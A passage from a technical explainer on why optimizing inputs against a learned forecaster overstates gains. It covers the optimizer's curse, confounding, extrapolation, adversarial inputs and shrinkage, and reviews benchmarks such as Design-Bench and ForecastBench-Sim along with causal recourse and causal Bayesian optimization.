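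Critics have also questioned what it means for such an agent to have "learned" a causal model. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the theorem is only about behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may not use anything like that model internally. This objection matters little for an input search, because the searcher needs correct answers but doesn't need to know how the forecaster produces them. The post also objects that real agents have to find out for themselves what has changed. One of the paper's authors replied that this is harder than being told, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much.

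The theorem suggests testing a forecaster by asking for its predictions under a new way of assigning the input and comparing them with what happens. Suppose the office announces that next month it will fill the course by lottery. A forecaster with the right causal model would lower its prediction for people on the course from 63% to 52.5%, because fewer of them would be motivated. The office's own model has no input for how people got their places, so it would still predict 63%.

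## Why the best-scoring input usually disappoints

Confounding is only one reason a predicted gain can be too large. Even if a forecaster is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for every input, the input with the highest score will on average do worse than its score. This effect is called the *optimiser's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the name in a study of how companies choose between projects using estimated values.

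Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Let $s$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; V_s - \mu_m \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m.$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $m$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $s$. The estimates don't affect which option is $m$, so the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero unless the search always finds the best option.

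Smith and Winkler calculated the shortfall for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

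Errors common to all the options do less harm. If a company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, it overestimates the value of every plan for drilling there, so the error has little effect on which plan looks best.

### One hundred versions of a letter

Suppose a language model writes 100 versions of a job-seeker's application letter, and a forecaster estimates the probability that each one will lead to an interview. The true probabilities average 30% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so most of the letters are about equally good. The forecaster's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

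The scores vary more than the true rates because they include errors as well as the real differences. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.4$ points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring letter should score about 30 + 2.51 × 5.4 = 43.5%.

To estimate its true rate, we need to know how much of the variation in scores is real. With $m$ now standing for the average true rate, $\sigma_\mu$ for the standard deviation of the true rates and $\sigma_e$ for that of the errors, the expected true rate of a letter with score $V$ is

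$$E[\mu \mid V] = m + h^2\,(V - m), \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $h^2$ = 4/29, so only about 14% of the best letter's 13.5-point lead is real, and its true rate is about 32%. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates as

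$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_K$ is the average position of the highest of $K$ draws, such as 2.51 for 100. A longer search raises $\kappa_K$ and therefore the overstatement:

| Letters scored | Best score | Its true rate | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.3% | 31.1% | 7 |
| 100 | 43.5% | 31.9% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 47.5% | 32.4% | 15 |
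| 10,000 | 50.7% | 32.9% | 18 |

Scoring 10,000 letters instead of 100 adds 7 points to the best score and only 1 point to the true rate.

Sending the top letter is still the right decision. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, the mistake is in the result the job-seeker expects. The chosen letter is about 2 points better than average, although the best of the 100 would have a true rate of about 35%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two gaps here. The score of 43.5% is about 12 points above the chosen letter's true rate and 8.5 points above the best letter's.

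The highest-scoring letter can be the wrong choice if the forecaster is more certain about some letters than others. Suppose another letter scores 36%, but with an error of 2 points instead of 5. Half of its lead over the average is real, so its expected true rate is 33%, and it is a better choice than the letter that scored 43.5%.

Even a single candidate can disappoint if people act only when the predicted gain is positive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a harmful change whose true effect is −e, estimated with errors that have a standard deviation of e. About 16% of the time, the error is large enough to make the change look helpful, and in those cases the estimate is on average 1.53e too high. Someone who adopts every change with a positive predicted gain will therefore adopt some harmful ones and believe they help.

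### Extrapolation

A forecaster's errors are usually larger for inputs unlike those in its data. Suppose the job-seeker adds 100 unusual letters, perhaps in verse or as a dialogue. Their true rates have the same average and spread as those of the ordinary letters, but the forecaster's data contains few letters like them, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring unusual letter should score about 56%, compared with 43.5% for the highest-scoring ordinary one, so the search will nearly always choose an unusual letter. The chosen letter's true rate is about 31%, slightly lower than the true rate of the highest-scoring ordinary letter.

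A search tends to go where the forecaster is least reliable, even if the options there are no better. Gradient ascent can get there quickly because each step follows the model's slope, and nothing in the calculation stops it at the edge of the data. Engineers often search a *surrogate*, a learned model that stands in for the real outcome, because testing each new protein or material would cost too much. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review such methods in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* and use the term *objective hacking* for searches that exploit a surrogate's errors in regions without training data.

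A model can also be badly wrong in a small region that its data do cover. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example, adapted here to a furnace. As the heat rises from zero to 95% of the maximum, the chance that a casting passes inspection climbs steadily from 0 to 60%. Above 95%, the chance falls, reaching zero at full heat. The engineer has unlimited records in which the heat was set at random, and fits a straight line through the origin to them.

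The fitted line is within 4.4 percentage points of the true pass rate at every heat setting up to 95%. It keeps rising after the true curve turns down, so the search picks full heat, where the predicted pass rate is 58.5% but the true rate is zero. The model looks accurate on average because only a twentieth of the records come from the region where it fails.

### Adversarial inputs

A search can also find a change that raises the score a lot but has no effect in the world. Computer scientists call such an input *adversarial*. Wachter and colleagues compared their own method to the standard example, pictures altered in ways a person can't see.

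Many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the search moves every input by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, though no single input has changed much. The gradient gives the right direction for each input.

With extrapolation, the input really is different and the outcome may well change, but the model predicts that change badly. An unusual letter, for example, might do very well or very badly. An adversarial change to a letter might swap a few words for synonyms, which no employer would notice. That swap has no real effect, so the whole predicted gain is an error.

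Keeping changes small protects against some extrapolation, but it can make adversarial inputs more likely. Penalizing distance steers the search toward the smallest change that moves the score, and adversarial changes are very small. A person can often check whether anything that matters has changed in a text or picture, but with a table of numbers, such as a firm's accounts, nobody may know whether a small change matters.

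### How a search selects for confounding

Random errors and confounding both raise some scores above the truth, and a search can't distinguish them. Write the predicted gain of change $i$ as

$$g_i = \tau_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the true effect, $b_i$ the bias from confounding and $e_i$ the random error from limited data. The change with the largest $g_i$ will usually have an above-average value of all three.

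Suppose the employment office scores 100 possible changes to a job-seeker's situation. For simplicity, let the three parts be independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the biases and random errors each have one of 5 points. On average, the predicted gain of the best-scoring change breaks down like this:

| Part of the predicted gain | With the current records | With unlimited records of the same kind |
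|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Confounding | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Random error | 8.5 | 0 |
| Total | 18.4 | 13.5 |

Unlimited records remove the random error and lower the total by 5 points, but the winner's true effect rises by only half a point. Its confounding bias grows from 8.5 to 11.6 points, because random error no longer influences which change wins and the choice depends more on bias. The larger dataset would also give the office a very narrow margin of error around 13.5, making the estimate look more trustworthy than before.

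The danger would be smaller if the biases were all similar, or if the most helpful changes had the largest biases, but we have little reason to expect either when searching over many unrelated inputs.

### Shrinkage and fresh scores

The common ways to make a search less optimistic correct for random error or extrapolation, but by themselves they don't address confounding. To remove confounding, the office still needs variables that meet the back-door condition, or data from an experiment.

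Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage. The office combines each estimate with its prior beliefs about the options, then ranks the options by the results. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and have the same prior average, the order stays the same and only the expected gain falls. If some are more uncertain, they move further towards the average and may lose their places in the ranking, as the letter with a score of 43.5% did.

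This works only if the office knows how much the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get such probabilities. In the letters example, someone who wrongly assumed that true rates vary as much as the errors would set $h^2$ to one half and expect about 37% from the best letter, which is 5 points too high. The office can estimate the variance of the true rates by subtracting the error variance of 25 from the scores' variance of 29, which leaves 4. But with 100 letters, that estimate has a standard error of about 4, so the office can hardly tell from the data whether the letters differ at all. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version worked well in evaluations at Meta even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

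If the office estimates the real variation from its own records, the estimate will also include confounding, which shrinkage then won't fully remove. In the search over 100 changes, shrinkage would reduce the winner's predicted gain from 18.4 points to 9.9, of which 1.4 are real. To reduce the prediction to 1.4, the office would have to know how large its biases typically are, perhaps from comparing earlier predictions with randomised trials.

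Another remedy is to discard the winning score and estimate the winner again with new data. If the job-seeker could send the top letter to a new set of employers, the share offering an interview would average 32%, because luck in the first round doesn't affect the second. An office that has only records can split them in two, choose the winner with a model fitted to one half, and rescore it with a model fitted to the other. For the 100 changes, the winner's new score would average about 8 points, less than 9.9 because models fitted to half of the records have larger random errors, which lead to a worse choice. Only about 1 of the 8 points is real, since both halves contain the same confounding.

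Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data can fail even without confounding. In the furnace example, both halves of the records give the same straight line, so the second model also gives the false 58.5%. They also construct a case in which the model has the right form. Refugees go to town A or town B, and their chance of getting a job depends on a skill score $x$ in the same way in both towns. Assignment is random, but almost everyone goes to B.

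The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for $x$ among people in town B. The data from B determine only their sum, $c$, and there are few people in A to separate them. Many methods handle this uncertainty with *regularization*, which penalizes large coefficients. Here the penalty is the sum of their squares, so two coefficients of $c/2$ incur a smaller penalty than a single one of $c$. The model therefore splits the effect equally. It makes accurate predictions for B, but it wrongly predicts that skill matters only half as much in A and that unskilled people would do better there. Sending them to A gives a false average gain of about $0.2c$ across all refugees. A model fitted to the other half of the data splits the coefficients in the same way and gives the same false gain.

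This way of measuring gains is very common. In ten years of the journal *Management Science*, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose decisions and reported an improvement. All but two calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 of them used the same model that they had used to choose the decisions. In a simulation of refugee placement where no assignment could beat chance, this method gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may be real, but the simulation shows that the method could have produced them even if no assignment was better than chance.

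Bastani and colleagues prefer a method that uses no predictions. If past cases received their inputs at random, with known probabilities, an analyst can look only at the people who happened to get what the search would have recommended, and weight each person's outcome by one over the probability of that assignment. This gives an unbiased estimate of how well the recommendations would do, as long as the search didn't use those people's data. The method needs many matching cases, but in a search over 8,000 equally likely combinations, only about one past case in 8,000 would match the recommendation.

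### Cautious searches

The searcher can make uncertain options less likely to win, instead of correcting the winner's score afterwards. One way is to rank the options by a lower confidence bound, the score minus a multiple of its standard error. Mueller and colleagues' cautious method ranks changes in much the same way.

After a long search, subtracting the usual multiple of the standard error may not be enough. A one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.64 standard errors below the score, which gives 43.5 − 8.2 = 35.3% for the best ordinary letter and about 39% for the best unusual one. The unusual letter still ranks first, and both bounds are above the true rates. The searcher would have to subtract about 2.4 standard errors for the ordinary letter to rank first. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides bounds that remain valid for the best-scoring option,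 even if the errors of different options are related.

The bound also depends on an accurate standard error. Kim and colleagues note that the uncertainty estimates of deep neural networks can be unreliable. A standard error also normally covers only random error, which shrinks as the data grow, so with enough data the lower bound for the job-seeker's course would still be almost 26 points.

A simpler approach is to keep the search near the data, using the plausibility penalties and limits that search software offers. This assumes that the model is accurate wherever data are plentiful and that some good options are nearby. It also rules out improvements that nobody has tried. It would not have helped the engineer much, because the records include plenty of castings made at full heat. It would not help with the course either, because half of the job-seekers in the records took it.

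*Conservative training* changes the model instead of the search. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, list it among the ways to stop surrogates from overestimating inputs outside their data. A common version fits the model by minimizing

$$\underbrace{\text{average}\,(f(x) - y)^2}_{\text{on the data}} \;+\; \alpha \Big[\underbrace{\text{average } f(x)}_{\text{on inputs the search reaches}} - \underbrace{\text{average } f(x)}_{\text{on the data}}\Big].$$

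The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second lowers the model's scores on the inputs that a search moves towards and raises them on real cases. During training, the software runs short searches on the current model to find the inputs whose scores it should lower.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strong this correction is. If it is too small, the search still moves into regions with no data, and if it is too large, the search stays close to inputs already in the data. The right value depends on how wrong the model is about untried inputs, and a fixed dataset contains no outcomes for those. The penalty targets scores that the data don't support, but a confounded gain, such as the 26 points for the course, has plenty of support in the data.

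### When a fixed dataset is enough

We would like to know in advance whether a set of records is good enough to search. The usual standard for a good predictive model is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A set of possible functions meets it if a reasonable number of examples will, with high probability, produce a model that is accurate on most new cases of the same kind.

Qian and colleagues review earlier proofs that accurate prediction is not enough for a search. Balkanski and Singer constructed functions with values between 0 and 1 that are PAC learnable (a model can learn from examples to predict them well) and easy to minimize for anyone who can measure the value of any input. But no method that has only a reasonable number of recorded examples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the true minimum. Someone who uses an accurate model to minimize a customer's chance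 of leaving might therefore end up 50 percentage points above the lowest achievable chance.

The best inputs can depend on details that almost no example reveals. For example, one combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs might always lead to success, while every other combination succeeds half the time. A model that always predicts 50% would be right for all but one of about a million combinations, but useless for finding the best one.

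A model can rarely be accurate on every input, but Qian and colleagues prove that in several settings it only has to be accurate on the search's path, meaning every input that the search scores while it runs on the model. One setting is a *greedy* search, which builds a set by adding the best item at each step. Suppose the office chooses ten places to advertise, and each new place reaches fewer additional people than it would have on its own. With exact values, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 65% as many people as the best ten places. By their formula, the guarantee falls to 59% if the model's predictions along the path may be off by 1%, and to 42% if they may be off by 5%. They prove similar results for a local search and for gradient descent on convex functions, which have no false minima for a search to get stuck in.

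The condition is hard to check before acting. The search's path depends on the fitted model and tends to lead to inputs that the model overrates. Good average accuracy on held-out records doesn't show that the model is accurate for those inputs.

Average error can also mislead because a search depends only on how the model ranks the letters. Suppose one model rates every letter 10 points too high. Its average error is 10 points, but a search using it still picks the best letter. Another model rates 99 letters exactly right and one poor letter 20 points too high, enough to rank it first. A search using this model picks the poor letter, even though the average error is 0.2 points.

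Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, develop this idea. They define the *ranking error* as the probability that a model places a nearly optimal input below a clearly worse one. If the true values of such pairs always differ by at least $\gamma$, then

$$\text{ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,\big(R_{\text{near}} + R_{\text{far}}\big),$$

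where $R_{\text{near}}$ and $R_{\text{far}}$ are the model's average squared errors on the nearly optimal inputs and on the rest. If both are 25, which corresponds to errors of about 5 points, and the gap is 20 points, the ranking error is at most 50%. For a gap of 2 points the formula gives a limit of 50, which is no limit at all for a probability.

Training a model directly on which of two inputs did better avoids the factor $1/\gamma^2$. Lyu and colleagues conclude that this is provably better than minimizing squared error when the gaps are small and the training data are not too different from the best inputs. But their proof compares upper bounds on the two errors, so it doesn't establish which error is smaller. The bound for ranking also includes a term for the mismatch between the training data and the best inputs, which the final bound for squared error omits.

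A model trained only to rank also has the practical disadvantage that its scores have no fixed scale. It can rank coaching above the course but can't estimate how many points either would add, so the office would still not know whether coaching was worth its cost.

The mismatch term grows with the distance between the best inputs and the data. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a standard mathematical function with three peaks, training only on the worst 60% of the sampled points. Ranking errors increased with distance from the data for all three training methods, including their own. They conclude that no method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation if the best inputs are far enough from the data.

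These results all assume that, apart from random noise, each record shows the outcome that setting the input to that value would produce. The office's records don't meet this condition, so even a search that met every other requirement would reliably find only the input with the highest recorded success rate.

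## Tests in simulated worlds and benchmarks where the truth is known

The employment office sees each job-seeker either with the course or without it, so it can never compare her predicted gain with the true effect on her. In a simulation, a researcher can see both outcomes. She copies the state of a simulated world, changes one input in the copy and runs both versions forward. If she repeats this many times, the difference in how often the outcome occurs is the true effect in that world. Confounders can't affect the comparison, because she chose which copy got the change.

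### Altering a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies this idea to Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, research technologies and fight wars. The computer plays a game up to turn 60 and saves it. A language model then reads a report on the state of the game and gives probabilities for later events, such as whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, so the answers are available right away.

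To study interventions, the researchers copy the saved game, alter the copy and play it on. They have tried two alterations, switching a civilization's government to a Republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model answers the same questions twice, once from the ordinary report and once after being told about the alteration.

The alteration matters because a civilization normally has to discover the technology for a Republic before it can become one. Those that switch by themselves are therefore probably more advanced than the rest and might do better under any government. Editing the saved game breaks the link between being advanced and becoming a republic, so the question is about $P(Y \mid do(X))$. Lee and colleagues also plan questions about $P(Y \mid X)$, using civilizations that made the change themselves, but haven't released them. Until they do, the benchmark can't show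 whether a forecaster confuses the two probabilities, as the office's model does.

The benchmark grades yes-or-no forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over the forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions about unaltered games, nine selected models scored between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than a constant 50%. The models made very few mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports almost perfectly and their difficulty was in forecasting.

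The intervention tests used the same nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Each model's average "intervention gain" was positive for both alterations, ranging from +0.029 to +0.057 for the Republic and from +0.013 to +0.062 for the gold.

An intervention gain is different from a predicted gain. Let $p_0$ be the model's forecast before it learns about the alteration, $p_1$ its forecast afterwards, and $y_{do}$ the outcome in the altered game. The paper doesn't state the unit of the gains, but if they are differences in Brier score, the gain on one question is

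$$(p_0 - y_{do})^2 - (p_1 - y_{do})^2.$$

A positive value means news of the alteration moved the forecast closer to what happened in the altered game. The reported averages are small, equal to the gains from moving every forecast from 50% to between 51% and 57%, always in the right direction.

The formula leaves out what happened in the original game, so a model can get a positive gain for predicting an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose it gives a civilization a 40% chance of having a large treasury at turn 90, and raises this to 60% when the extra gold is added to its input. If the treasury is large in the altered game, the gain is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. But the treasury may have been just as large in the original game, in which case the gold made no difference. A model that underestimates treasuries in general could score well by raising its forecast after any good news. To test the predicted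 effect, the researchers would have to compare $p_1 - p_0$ with the difference between the two games.

Even that comparison would be very noisy with a single pair of games, because the event either occurs in a game or doesn't. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each saved game many times with different random numbers and using the share of replays in which the event occurs. For an event with a chance near 50%, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 replays of each version. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 5,000 replays of each.

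The researchers also checked whether the models were just reacting to the word "if". They gave Claude Opus 4.5, which is not one of the nine models, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as its baseline of 0.169. With the real switch to a Republic, its score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the content of the intervention, not the conditional wording, caused the change.

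This shows that Opus 4.5 responded to the intervention, but a higher Brier score is a worse one. The paper doesn't make clear which game's outcomes produced the 0.360. If all three scores use the altered game, learning about the Republic made the forecasts much worse (a gain of about −0.19), the opposite of the result for the nine models. If they use the original game, the rise shows only that the forecasts changed, since even a perfect forecast of the altered game could score badly against the original. If each score uses a different game, the three aren't comparable. The test doesn't show under any of these readings that Opus 4.5 predicted the effect correctly.

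Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations. The tests didn't require a model to choose the best intervention, so they don't test an input search. The software could support such a test fairly easily. Researchers would use a model to score a hundred possible alterations to a saved game, then make the highest-scoring one and replay the game to see how much of the predicted gain occurred.

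### Searching for designs with known scores

Engineers have tested complete searches, though with learned surrogates instead of language models. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight tasks in which a search has to find a good design using only a fixed set of records, without testing any designs along the way.

The benchmark starts from a large set of designs with known scores and usually hides the best ones from the search. For one task, laboratory measurements show how strongly one human protein binds to every eight-letter DNA sequence. The search receives only the weaker half, 32,898 sequences, and has to propose sequences that bind strongly. The benchmark then looks up the measured strength of each proposal. In two other tasks, the search chooses the size, position and angle of a robot's limbs, and a physics simulator measures how well the robot moves. Scores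 are scaled so that the worst design in the full set gets 0 and the best gets 1, and a new design can score below 0 or above 1.

A search can find a design better than any in the records if the outcome is a sum of separate parts. Suppose some job-seekers took a course and others had coaching, but nobody had both. If the effect of having both is the sum of the two separate effects, a model fitted to the records can correctly predict that having both is best. But if the coaching covers the same material as the course, the model will overestimate the benefit of having both.

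Each search proposes 128 designs. The table gives true scores for two methods on five of the tasks. *Plain* search is gradient ascent on an ordinary neural network, and *conservative* search uses a network trained to give lower predicted scores to the inputs that a search moves towards. The typical design is the median of the 128.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain: best of 128 | Plain: typical | Conservative: best of 128 | Conservative: typical |
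|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Ant robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Plain search did well on short DNA sequences and badly on robots. It started from the 128 best designs in the data, but on the Ant task its best result was much worse than the best of those. Each step should raise the predicted score, so the predicted scores presumably rose while the robots got slower. The published tables contain only true scores, so we can't calculate how far the results fell short of the predictions.

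The robot tasks are hard partly because a small change to a design can greatly affect performance. In one D'Kitty design, turning the front right leg slightly while keeping everything else the same sharply reduced the robot's performance. A smooth model fitted to a few thousand examples can easily miss such a drop.

Scoring a method by the best of its 128 designs also makes it look better than it would in use, because finding that design means building and testing all 128. A laboratory may be able to do that, but an office advising one job-seeker can't. The eight-letter DNA sequences were the only case where the typical conservative design was clearly better than the best one in the data. On the Ant task, the best design from an evolutionary search scored 1.21, higher than any in the full dataset, but the typical design from the same search scored −0.05, lower than the worst. Someone using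 an ordinary input search would act on the design with the highest predicted score, and the benchmark doesn't report that design's true score separately.

### What conservative models gain

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the conservative method. The conservative method's best designs averaged a score of 0.985 across seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for the strongest alternative, which averages the predictions of several networks. It was the only method whose best design scored higher than the best design in the data on every task.

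Most of that lead comes from one task, in which the search sets the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot. The conservative method scored 2.06 there, about twice the score of the best controller in the data. Without this task, its average falls to 0.81, compared with 0.80 for an older method that generates designs directly from a desired score.

In tests on two tasks, the conservative method's true score also stayed high as the search took more steps, while plain gradient search was more sensitive to the number of steps. This stability is useful when nobody can check the results, because a design's true quality can fall while its predicted score keeps rising, and someone who has only the predictions can't see when the decline begins.

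More recent results are less favourable to conservative training. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on the five tasks in the table, ranking them by the best of the 128 designs each produced. The original conservative method had an average rank of 10.3, slightly better than 12.0 for plain gradient ascent. It scored much higher on the Ant robot (0.92 against 0.27) but lower on superconductors (0.46 against 0.51). Conservative training helps most when the search would otherwise choose poor designs, but it can prevent real improvements when the ordinary model extrapolates well.

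The new method by Qian and colleagues came first, with an average rank of 3.1. It arranges recorded designs into sequences of nearby, mostly improving steps, and trains a generator to continue them. A method that trains its model to rank designs came second with 4.8, which fits the theoretical argument that ordering designs correctly matters more for a search than predicting their values accurately. The new method's best designs beat those in the data on all five tasks. But Qian and colleagues chose the comparison, and the two leading methods differ by much less on most tasks than one would expect from their ranks.

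We can learn little about confounding from these results. Every design in the records was built, simulated or measured, and its score depends only on the design and random noise. No factor like the job-seekers' motivation affects both the choice of design and the score. The benchmark therefore tests how well a search handles extrapolation and random error. A method could rank first on every task and still recommend the office's course because it mistook the effect of motivation for the effect of the course.

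### When the judge is also a model

*Design-Bench* describes six of its eight tasks as having an exact judge, such as a table of measurements or a simulator. For the other two, testing a design would require making a new material or molecule, so the benchmark uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

In the superconductor task, each search gets 17,010 known materials and proposes new chemical formulas that should superconduct at a high temperature. A separate model, which was trained on those materials plus about 4,250 with higher superconducting temperatures, scores the proposals. Its ranking of materials it hadn't seen had a correlation of about 0.92 with their measured ranking, which is very good for ordinary prediction. But that correlation was measured on real materials, and a search may propose formulas unlike any of them. The score of 0.52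 for plain gradient search comes from the scoring model's predictions for formulas that nobody has made.

The judge for the drug task is weaker, with a correlation of 0.71. Trabucco and colleagues chose this drug test because its correlation was unusually high. For most other tests in the same database, it was below 0.5. They defend learned judges as a compromise, since a benchmark that required a laboratory experiment for every proposal would be too slow and expensive to use.

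A learned judge can still catch many of a surrogate's mistakes, because it was trained on more data and is a different kind of model, but it can't be relied on to catch mistakes that both models share. If certain elements appear only in materials that someone measured badly, both models will learn the same error, and the benchmark will count a false gain as real. Learned judges can also fail to distinguish between methods. In a protein task left out of the final benchmark, eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865.

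Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between how realistic a benchmark is and how easy it is to check whether a proposal works. Mathematical functions are easy to compute and their true values are known exactly, but they are often smoother than real problems. In a real protein, for instance, changing a single amino acid can abruptly change how the protein behaves.

### Accepted but no better

The benchmarks above use models whose inputs help cause the outcome. Many real forecasters also use inputs that the outcome causes, such as symptoms of a disease. Changing a symptom can change the prediction without changing the disease.

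Suppose a venue wants to keep out infected people. Of 1,000 people, 200 are infected, and 160 of those have a cough. Of the 800 healthy people, 80 have a cough. A model whose only input is whether a person has a cough correctly predicts a 67% chance of infection for those who do (160 out of 240) and a 5% chance for those who don't (40 out of 760). The venue admits anyone with a predicted risk below 10%.

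Following advice from an input search, all 240 people with a cough take medicine to suppress it. The model now gives each of them a 5% risk of infection and the venue lets them in, although 160 of them are still infected. Their predicted risk falls by about 61 percentage points, but the medicine has no effect on whether they are infected. The advice also makes the model less accurate, because once nobody coughs, 20% of the people it rates at 5% are infected.

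Gunnar König and colleagues study this gap between acceptance and improvement in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. They simulated populations from known causal equations, so they could carry out a recommendation and check both the model's decision and the person's real state. Existing methods, including the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues, could get people accepted without improving their real state. Working out the consequences of each action doesn't prevent this, because cough medicine does stop the cough, and that changes the model's prediction.

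Their own method searches for actions that are likely to improve the real state, regardless of what any particular model would predict. For the infection, it could recommend vaccination in advance but would never recommend cough medicine. It then relies on a decision system that stays accurate after people have acted, so that those who improve are also accepted. In the simulations, the method achieved both improvement and acceptance when it had correct causal knowledge. The result depends heavily on that knowledge, which in this example is that infections cause coughs and not the reverse.

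If the inputs included only causes of the outcome, the search could not change a symptom. But the model would often be less accurate, because symptoms are very informative about who is ill. A venue that only wants to predict infections therefore has good reason to include symptoms, although that makes the model a poor guide for anyone who wants to avoid infection.

### Searching with a causal graph

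A search can use a known causal diagram to decide which inputs are worth changing. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Aglietti, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares such a search with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new candidate using a rough model of the results so far. In the paper's tests, both methods make each change in a simulator and observe the result, so they are closer to a series of experiments than to a search over a fixed forecaster.

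Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sets every input it can control. The causal version uses the diagram to leave out combinations of inputs that can't help. It also calculates starting estimates from existing records, correcting for confounding where the diagram allows it. In a small example, $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects the outcome. Setting $Z$ makes $X$ irrelevant, so the causal method only has to set $Z$. It found the best value faster than the ordinary method, which set both inputs every time.

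The saving can be much larger when there are many inputs. Aglietti and colleagues describe a diagram with 200 inputs, of which only two affect the outcome directly. Once those two are set, the other 198 make no difference, so a search can ignore them. This would also help with the optimiser's curse, because the search would have fewer chances to pick an input that looks good by accident.

In a larger artificial example with hidden confounders, the ordinary method never reached the best result. It always set all three inputs it could control, $B$, $D$ and $E$, but the best choice was to set only $B$ and $D$ and let $E$ respond. $E$ could be set directly only within a certain range, while a change in $B$ could push it further. Similarly, a family might be able to add at most $1,000 to a loan applicant's savings, while a better-paid job would let her save much more. A search that fixes her savings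 directly would miss the extra savings from the job.

These comparisons show the benefit of a correct diagram, since the researchers gave the causal method the same diagram that generated the data. They left the case of an unknown diagram for later work. The comparisons also don't show how badly a search over confounded records would do. The ordinary method observed the real result of every change it made, so confounding couldn't mislead it, although it still wasted effort and missed the best option.

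The paper's two applications provide weaker evidence. One looks for conditions that help coral reefs near Bermuda grow, but no one changed anything on a reef. Instead, the researchers fitted linear equations to 50 observations and used them as the simulator. They didn't run ordinary Bayesian optimisation here because it would have had to change five variables at once, and they allowed at most three.

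The other application searches for the doses of aspirin and a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, that minimise a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The best result was the full dose of the statin and no aspirin. The search can change only these two inputs, and according to the diagram it should set both, so the causal method and the ordinary one would explore the same combinations. Doctors use PSA as a marker to look for prostate cancer, but lowering it doesn't necessarily lower a man's risk of the disease.

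### What the builder leaves out

A simulation can show that a method fails under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are. Its builder decides which causes exist, how strong they are and which of them are included in the forecaster's inputs. Hidden confounders play no part in *Design-Bench*, but someone building a simulation to show the dangers of confounding can make them arbitrarily strong.

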